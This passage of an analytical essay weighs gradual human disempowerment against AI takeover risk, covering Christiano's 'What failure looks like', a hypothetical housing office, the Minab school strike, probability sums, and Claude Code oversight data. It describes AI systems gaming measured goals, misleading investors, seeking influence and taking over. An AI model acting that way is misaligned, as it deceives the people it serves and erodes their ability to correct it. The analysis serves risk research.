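Using one of these systems to correct the others could leave people more dependent on it. For example, if a government taxed AI companies to give everyone an income, citizens would depend for their living on a state that no longer depended on them for revenue. Kulveit and colleagues call this a shifted burden, because it solves the economic problem by relying more on politics just as politics is weakening. Companies can also spend their profits from automation on lobbying for more of it.

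People could keep getting richer early in this process. Suppose they direct 99% of the economy and AI systems direct 1%, and that the human part grows by 2% a year and the AI part by 20%. After 40 years, people would be more than twice as rich but would direct only about 13% of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and materials until some people can't afford necessities. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, a 2025 attempt to classify such dangers, describes how smaller disruptions could build up and weaken society until a critical event causes a catastrophe, with no single system to blame.

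Kulveit and colleagues explain why people might lose the power to correct these systems. Christiano had already described the direction the systems might then take, in the first half of his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. Trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure over a short time. A company can test which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but it can't use the same method to help Bob work out whether he *should* vote for her. Machine learning makes the first kind of task much easier, which widens the gap between our ability to pursue goals that are easy to measure and our ability to pursue those that aren't.

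Police forces could therefore get better at reducing reported crime, at first by preventing crimes and later by discouraging reports. Companies could increase profits by manipulating customers and regulators. People would notice some of this and choose better measures, but Christiano expects the systems to become too complicated for unaided human reasoning to repair. There might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, and a country that slowed down would fall behind. (In the second half of the essay, some AI systems do seek influence for themselves, which brings back takeover in the usual sense.)

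### Six sensible decisions

An imaginary city housing office shows how this could happen without anyone making an obviously bad choice.

1. The office is slow, so an AI system drafts each decision about who gets a flat. Caseworkers check and sign the drafts, and the wait falls from six months to two weeks.
2. An audit finds that when caseworkers overrule the system, the caseworkers are usually wrong. The city ends the checks and saves their salaries.
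3. Tenants start using AI to write appeals. Thousands arrive every week, and only another AI system can read them all.
4. The council tells the system to reduce complaints. It tests small changes to its rules and letters and keeps the ones that work. Some correct real faults, while others make a refusal sound so reasonable that people give up.
5. Few residents now have jobs, and most of the city's revenue comes from a data centre. When its owner needs land for a substation, the council offers a site that it had meant for flats.
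6. A new council promises to put families first. No employee understands the rules any more, so the councillors ask the system, which correctly advises that a change would cause months of delay. They drop the plan.

The system has done what the city asked at every step, no AI has sought power, and elections still take place. But residents can no longer appeal to a caseworker's judgement, the city hardly needs their taxes, and the people they elect can't easily change the policy.

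The city could have prevented much of it cheaply. If caseworkers still decided one case in twenty from scratch, some employees would know the rules. If they also interviewed tenants who had given up, the council would learn why complaints had fallen. One city can also learn from another's mistakes, but the process is much harder to stop if every city is under the same pressure to save money and the newspapers and courts that might expose the problem have gone through similar changes.

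### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile strike hit a primary school in Minab. At least 123 children died, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026).

The US military was using Maven, a targeting system made by Palantir. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes how Maven combined radar signals, satellite images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield, and suggested which unit should strike a target and with what weapons. According to The Decoder, the system included Anthropic's Claude and proposed roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war.

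The building had once been part of an Iranian naval site. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst flagged changes there in 2019, but the people choosing targets never saw the note because the computer systems were not connected. The Pentagon's target-development platform also contained alerts that some of the intelligence was old. Three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to recheck the intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

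People disagree about how much AI contributed to the school strike. Pentagon investigators blamed old intelligence and satellite images, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI, according to Bloomberg. Officials who spoke to The New York Times (2026) in March thought human error was a more likely cause than new technology, and the sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* agreed. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). More than four months after the strike, the government had not released the findings of its investigation, according to the Associated Press (2026).

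These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The software may have worked as its makers intended, while its speed made careful checking seem too slow. Semafor says that Maven condenses hours or days of planning into minutes. If an analyst needed two hours to verify each target, 1,000 targets would take 250 analysts a full working day. A commander would have to find those analysts, spread the strikes over more days, or skip checks.

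Still, the Minab case is weak evidence for gradual disempowerment. Officials could have heeded the warnings and apparently decided not to. Armies also made such mistakes before they had AI. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and blamed outdated maps. The Minab case does make it plausible that AI can contribute to mass deaths without malfunctioning or having any goal of its own, when the institution using it is in a hurry.

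### Would people let it happen?

US Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence after the Minab strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. This may well save lives, since software can compare far more satellite images than people can. But it also means that the military is using more AI to correct its dependence on one AI system, much as the housing office did with its appeals.

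Around 1950, the mathematician George Dantzig tried to plan his own diet with a method he had invented for solving planning problems. The computer's menu included 500 gallons of vinegar. When he removed vinegar from the list of foods, the new menu included 200 stock cubes a day. After a few more attempts, he went back to common sense. Dantzig could see from the absurd menus that the computer had optimized the wrong thing, and he was free to ignore them. People have less chance to object when a system acts without waiting for approval and its mistakes look like good service.

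AI might also help people repair the damage. In the discussion under Christiano's *What failure looks like*, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that a half-controlled world would be unstable, because people with fairly well-behaved AI would immediately use it to build better-behaved AI and undo most of the harm. If they had already lost the power to do that, they would soon lose nearly all control. Christiano had already granted that a robot takeover would soon follow in his scenario, perhaps in about a year, and that the gradual part could look brief to an onlooker. His median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. If Shulman is right, much of the risk from gradual loss of control should be counted as takeover risk, and adding the two would count some catastrophes twice.

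The best objection to the gradual story is that AI systems have owners. If the systems have no goals and follow instructions, the shareholders of an AI-run company can tell it to change course, and voters can tell the state to do the same. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI will do too much, too fast, for people to oversee, and that owners who interfere will lose out to competitors. Christiano imagines investors whose advisers manipulate them into thinking they have changed something. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he added that once people have built a collective system much more powerful than themselves, they eventually can't reverse the change, because almost everyone doing anything in the world, including AI systems, would oppose reversing it.

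Those replies work where owners have lost track of what their systems do, but Christiano's assume AI that misleads or resists people. An obedient and honest AI adviser could summarise a million decisions for its owner and point out the worrying ones. The main obstacle to owners keeping control would then be competition, which matters less to a company or country with a comfortable lead. But if owners do keep control, the risk depends on who they are. If a few owners have obedient machines and don't need workers, the danger of a coup or of Garfinkel's dictatorship returns. Broad ownership, honest AI and working elections would together avoid both loss of control and concentrated power. Kulveit et al. and Davidson et al. show that this combination won't maintain itself, but they don't show that it is impossible.

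Lock-in has been rare, as Garfinkel noted in 2018, and even brutal regimes have usually fallen, so it seems unlikely from history that concentrated power would be permanent. Kulveit and colleagues answer that all of those regimes depended on people and tended to collapse if they failed to meet people's basic needs. AI could remove that dependence. Their argument weakens the historical evidence, but there is no evidence that a regime without that dependence would last, since no society has yet run without human labour.

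It is also uncertain whether the process would continue smoothly for long enough. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for combining uninterrupted AI progress with growing human disempowerment. The criticism has some force, because building advanced AI takes chip factories, power stations and political calm, and a population that was losing its income might disrupt all of them while it still could. Kulveit and colleagues would expect better surveillance to prevent such disruption, but the surveillance would have to be in place before people became angry enough to protest.

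Finally, an economy is easier to change than the AI in the classic argument, even if the economy has a goal that none of its parts have. Christiano writes of "the collective optimization of millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals", which resists attempts at reform, so one might say that the gradual story still involves coherent goal pursuit, by the system as a whole. A competitive economy does push steadily towards profit, and companies will fight laws that threaten their profits. But unlike that AI, an economy has no single plan, can't pretend to be harmless until it is strong enough to win, and contains companies that would gain from reforms that others oppose.

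An engineer who inspected every model in the housing office would find none trying to gain power, so removing long-term goals from individual systems would not change how the office works. Political reformers would recognise the remedies, which are keeping people in some of the jobs, spreading ownership, and preventing any one person from commanding all the machines.

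## Does the total fall? Working the sums

Removing long-term goals from AI systems would close one route to catastrophe. Whether the total risk falls depends on how likely catastrophe was by that route and how much more likely it becomes by the others. Nobody knows the true figures, so this section starts with invented ones.

### Falling and moving at once

Suppose there is a 10% chance of an AI takeover this century and a 3% chance of a catastrophe by any other route, such as misuse, an accident or a dictatorship. If the two are independent, the chance of escaping both is 0.90 × 0.97, or 87.3%, so the total risk is 12.7%.

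Suppose someone becomes convinced that capable systems will lack coherent goals, and cuts the takeover figure to 1%. They also decide that obedient systems will be very useful to terrorists and would-be dictators, and double the other routes to 6%. The total is now 1 − 0.99 × 0.94, or 6.9%, which is nearly half what it was. The other routes now make up about six-sevenths of the risk, up from less than a quarter. So the total risk can fall even as risk moves to the other routes.

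To cancel the gain completely, the other routes would have to grow much more than this. How much more depends on where takeover started:

| Takeover risk | Total before the change | Other routes must rise from 3% to |
|---|---|---|
| Falls from 10% to 1% | 12.7% | 11.8% |
| Falls from 1% to 0.1% | 4.0% | 3.9% |

Takeover risk drops tenfold in both rows. In the first, risk from the other routes would have to almost quadruple to keep the total unchanged. In the second, a rise of less than a third would be enough, and nobody can estimate these risks precisely enough to rule that out. Garfinkel's estimate also fell tenfold, from somewhere between 1% and 10%, a range that spans both rows. So people who started with a low estimate of takeover risk have the least reason to be confident that the total falls.

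### More time for something else to go wrong

When a country eliminates malaria, heart disease causes more deaths, not just a larger share of them, because some of the people saved live long enough to die of it. Statisticians call such causes of death competing risks.

The same can happen with catastrophes. Let *a* be the yearly rate of takeover and *b* the yearly rate of catastrophe by other routes. Assume that both stay constant and that we count only whichever comes first. Over *T* years:

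chance that another route strikes first = *b* ÷ (*a* + *b*) × (1 − exp(−(*a* + *b*)*T*))

The last part of the formula is the chance that some catastrophe happens, and the fraction is the other routes' share of that chance. If *a* is 1%, *b* is 0.5% and *T* is 50 years, the chance of some catastrophe is 52.8%. The other routes come first in a third of those cases, which gives them an overall chance of 17.6%.

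If takeover then becomes impossible, the chance of catastrophe by another route rises to 22.1%, because there is more time for one to happen. But the total chance of catastrophe falls from 52.8% to 22.1%. Of the 35.2% of futures in which takeover would have come first, about 4.5 percentage points still end in another catastrophe, and the rest avoid catastrophe altogether.

Extra time alone can never cancel the whole gain from removing takeover, because some futures that avoid takeover will also avoid the other catastrophes. The total would return to 52.8% only if the yearly rate of other catastrophes tripled. Extra time also matters very little when the risks are small. If both rates were a tenth as high, removing takeover would raise the chance of catastrophe by other routes only from 2.4% to 2.5%.

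Competing risks also make it harder to interpret a falling estimate of takeover. The *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* collected answers from 75 AI safety and governance researchers in August 2020. Since entering the field, 69% of them had lowered their probability for the scenario in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, where a single hostile system quickly becomes able to dominate the world. The organisers point out that some may have done so because they expected another catastrophe to come first, rather than because they found the argument weaker. Someone who lowered their estimate for that reason has, if anything, become more worried overall.

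### What people do when they feel safer

People may also take more risks when they think a danger has shrunk. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) cites the classic example, Peltzman's 1975 study, which linked mandatory seat belts to more aggressive driving that partly offset the protection. An AI company that stops worrying about takeover might release models sooner, test them less and give them bigger jobs.

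This matters most when only the estimate has changed. Recalculating a bridge's strength doesn't make the bridge stronger, so if the city then lets heavier lorries across, a collapse becomes more likely.

Suppose that other routes carry a 3% risk while people fear takeover and 6% once they relax. The actual total then depends on what people believe as well as on the true risk of takeover:

| True takeover risk | People fear takeover | People have relaxed |
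|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.7% | 15.4% |
| 1% | 4.0% | 6.9% |

The person who revised the risk of takeover from 10% to 1% saw their estimate of the total fall from 12.7% to 6.9%. But if the true figure was always 1%, the actual total rose from 4.0% to 6.9% when everyone relaxed. If the revision was a mistake and the true figure was 10%, the total rose from 12.7% to 15.4%. The relaxed column probably understates the risk, because careless deployment would make takeover more likely too, but it also leaves out any help that wider use of AI gives to defenders.

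The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) take this worry further in *AI Safety*. They imagine a climber who is certain to fall. Giving her chalk lets her climb higher first, which makes the fall worse. A safety measure that delays the first serious AI failure until the system is more powerful could likewise make that failure worse. The argument's weak point is its assumption that the fall is certain. If a high fall is ten times as bad as a low one, the chalk is still worth having once it cuts the chance of falling below 10%.

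Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) provides some evidence from practice. In April, it judged the overall risk from Claude Mythos Preview to be "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic thought this was its best-aligned model, but it was also more capable than earlier models, and people used it more autonomously. In the model's system card, Anthropic attributed the extra risk to greater capability and the new uses it allowed, not to worse alignment. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* quotes the company's comparison with mountain guides, in which a careful, experienced guide may put clients in more danger than a careless novice.

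However, people gave the model harder work largely because it was more capable, and we can't tell how much their trust in its alignment contributed. Anthropic also kept the model from general release, which suggests the company had not become careless.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask users to approve many of its actions one by one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how, after several months of safety tests, the company switched most individual and team customers to an automated check by default, so that the agent could work longer without interruption. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 2.4% of those with the automated check and 6.3% of those with manual approval. Business customers who adopted the automated check also submitted about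 25% more code changes.

If harm grows in proportion to output, total harm would be 2.4 × 1.25 ÷ 6.3, or about 48% of what it was. Output would have to rise 2.6-fold to cancel the improvement. This estimate is rough because the percentages cover flagged sessions, users chose which mode to work in, and Anthropic was assessing its own product. The measure includes harms such as deleted records in a company's database, but would miss a much rarer disaster that becomes possible when agents run unwatched for hours.

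People still supervise an agent as they come to trust it more, but they do it differently. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt more often during complex tasks. Approving each action by hand didn't work very well anyway. When Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do this, they blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

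With seat belts and coding agents, the extra risk-taking seems to have cancelled only part of a real improvement in safety. That is encouraging for practical denial, where developers remove a real danger by building systems without long-term goals. In predictive denial, the systems were never going to have such goals, so there is no improvement to offset and any relaxation adds to the danger. Nobody has measured how far companies and governments would relax if they stopped believing that AI could take over.

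### Dangers that come together

The sums so far treat the routes as independent, which they probably aren't. With takeover at 10% and other routes at 3%, this makes little difference. The total is 13% if the two never occur together and 10% if the other catastrophes happen only alongside a takeover, so the 12.7% calculated by assuming independence is off by at most 2.7 percentage points.

Overlap matters much more when the risks are larger. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 AI risks over the next five years. If governments and organisations took no further measures, the experts put the chance of catastrophe at 21% from weapons and cyberattacks, 18% from centralized power and about 17% from misaligned AI. Taking only those three:

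| How the three overlap | Total | Total without misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| They never occur together | 56% | 39% |
| They are independent | 46% | 35% |
| The smaller two occur only alongside the largest | 21% | 21% |

In the last row, eliminating misalignment doesn't lower the total risk, because every future in which it would have caused a catastrophe also includes an attack. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for a combined probability, and they warn that the outcomes are likely to be correlated. Eighteen of the 24 risks had estimated probabilities of 10% or more. If they were all independent, the chance of some catastrophe within five years would be at least 85%, but the experts never endorsed that figure.

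These percentages also look alarming partly because the threshold for a catastrophe is low. A catastrophe here means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. A very bad computer virus could qualify through financial losses alone, so the figures can't be compared with Carlsmith's 5% estimate for the permanent loss of human power.

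An anonymous reviewer of Carlsmith's report complained that it neglected correlations between catastrophic misuse and catastrophic misalignment. A race between AI companies could easily make both more likely, since a company in a hurry may neglect security as well as alignment research. In that case, evidence that developers are careful should lower both estimates. Saeri's experts similarly thought that pragmatic, cost-effective measures would cut the risk of misalignment to 9%, of weapons and cyberattacks to 12% and of centralized power to 11%.

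But the reviewer also suggested that misuse might warn people to correct their mistakes. An AI-assisted terrorist attack that killed a few hundred people might persuade governments to supervise the most capable systems, which would make a later takeover less likely. The two risks would then partly offset each other.

Remedies can also work against each other. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Boaz Barak (2026), a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, sorts the ways AI could go badly wrong into misuse, misalignment, concentration of power, a shift towards authoritarian countries, and a "hot mess" of many causes. He points out that restricting the best models to trusted people helps against misuse but concentrates power, while spreading them widely does the reverse. If fear of misuse replaces fear of takeover and governments respond by limiting access, the risk could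 move again, from misuse to concentration of power.

Barak gives no percentages, but he guesses that if things go badly, the cause will be a "hot mess", by which he means events in the world, not the random model errors that Hägele and colleagues measured. In his example, job losses turn the public against AI, and a terrorist attack leads the US government to withdraw new models from general use. The United States and China then develop AI in secret, until one of them believes it has a temporary lead and strikes first.

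A list of separate routes can easily leave out a catastrophe like this. Suppose three setbacks each have a 30% chance, and they amount to a catastrophe only if all three happen. If they are independent, the chance of all three is 2.7%. If one tends to bring on the next, it could be as high as 30%. Barak's example doesn't need an AI with its own goals, so it would be only a little less likely if AI lacked coherent goals.

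### People who have split their estimates

Most published estimates, like Carlsmith's 5%, cover a single route. A few people have estimated more than one, though their definitions and deadlines differ.

The forecaster Eli Lifland, another reviewer of Carlsmith's report, put the risk from power-seeking AI by 2070 at 30%, and guessed 35% to 40% for an existential catastrophe from AI by any route. In 2023, Christiano gave a 22% chance of AI takeover and a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. Of the 24-point difference, 9 points were for most people dying in some other way, such as a more destructive war, and 15 were for mistakes such as creating a permanent dystopia. Christiano warned that his numbers changed from day to day, and he has since become much more worried about a takeover soon.

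In a critical review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog gave a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI would kill or disempower everyone, and about an 8% chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways. Harms, a researcher at MIRI, wrote a reply praising the review for engaging seriously with the subject.

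The last column below shows the risk that would remain if takeover were impossible and nothing else changed. It assumes that other catastrophes would be as likely in the futures that would have had a takeover as in the rest. Christiano gives other catastrophes 24 of the 78 percentage points not assigned to takeover, so his remaining risk is 31%.

| | Takeover | All routes | Without takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
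| Lifland | 30% | 35–40% | 7–14% |
| Christiano (2023) | 22% | 46% | 31% |
| Bentham's Bulldog | 2.6% | about 10% | about 8% |

All three totals fall, Lifland's by roughly two-thirds or more, Christiano's by a third and Bentham's Bulldog's by about a quarter. Lifland's drop may be even larger, because some of the extra 5 to 10 points could come from takeovers that Carlsmith's premises don't cover.

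Nobody in the table thinks takeover is impossible, so a more realistic test is to see what doubts about goals do to one person's estimate. Bentham's Bulldog reached 2.6% by multiplying the chances that five possible obstacles all fail to prevent disaster:

1. People never build superintelligent agents (10%).
2. Ordinary training turns out to be enough to align them (70%).
3. If not, better methods succeed (70%).
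4. If those fail too, a near miss leads people to shut the AI down (60%).
5. The AI turns out to be unable to kill or disempower everyone (20%).

The takeover figure is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%. The second obstacle depends a good deal on doubts about goals. Bentham's Bulldog sees no convincing reason why training should produce an AI that maximizes something without limit, and cites Shah on coherence arguments. Without this obstacle, the takeover figure would be 8.6%, and the total would be about 16% rather than about 10%. So even if we credit the whole 70% to doubts about goals, which is too generous, they remove only about a third of the total.

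Asked to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, the researchers in the 2020 survey disagreed widely about how. Their median probabilities for five named scenarios, including war and misuse, were all between 10% and 12.5%, with 20% for "other scenarios". Yet for each of the five, at least one researcher gave a probability of 70% or more. The median researcher put half the probability on the three scenarios involving misaligned AI, but one of those was the first half of Christiano's *What failure looks like*, where people lose influence gradually. The researchers' median confidence in their own answers was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

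### When the reasons change but the worry doesn't

In his 2018 talk, Garfinkel warned of "justification drift", in which a community's interest in AI stays constant while its reasons for that interest keep changing. He saw this as a warning sign that the members may have settled on the conclusion and be looking for arguments to support it. He thought effective altruists were at particular risk because AI is fun to talk about and had become part of their culture. He also noted that few sceptical experts had bothered to write careful replies, and that nobody gets quick feedback on attempts to improve the distant future.

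The 2020 survey fits the pattern he described. Most of the researchers had become less convinced by the *Superintelligence* scenario but were still working on AI risk, and almost all the other scenarios had become prominent only in the previous four years or so. But this could partly reflect who answered, since anyone who stopped believing the takeover argument and found no other reason to worry had probably left the field and wouldn't have received the survey.

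The natural reply is that separate reasons can each be sound. A homeowner who replaces dangerous wiring can still sensibly insure against burglary and floods. People also have different reasons from the start, as Garfinkel acknowledged, so a community's most popular argument can change without anyone switching arguments. Some reasons also rest on new evidence, such as AI agents breaking into real companies during tests, which nobody could have cited in 2018.

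Someone who has cut the risk of takeover from 10% to 1% but still puts the total at 12.7% must believe that the other routes carry a risk of 11.8%, and should be able to say what evidence raised it from 3%. If their only answer is that AI still seems very dangerous, Garfinkel's warning applies. Another test is whether the new reason would persuade someone who had never heard of the paperclip story.

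A lower total doesn't have to mean less effort. Anyone who would act on a 2% risk of catastrophe has no reason to stop at 6.9%, and Garfinkel himself favoured more work on AI in 2018, when he guessed that fewer than a hundred people were working on its very long-term risks. But the kind of work should change. If six-sevenths of the risk now comes from misuse, accidents and concentrated power, a funder who still spends nearly everything on finding hidden goals in AI systems needs a further reason, such as evidence that this work is much more likely to succeed than work on the other risks.
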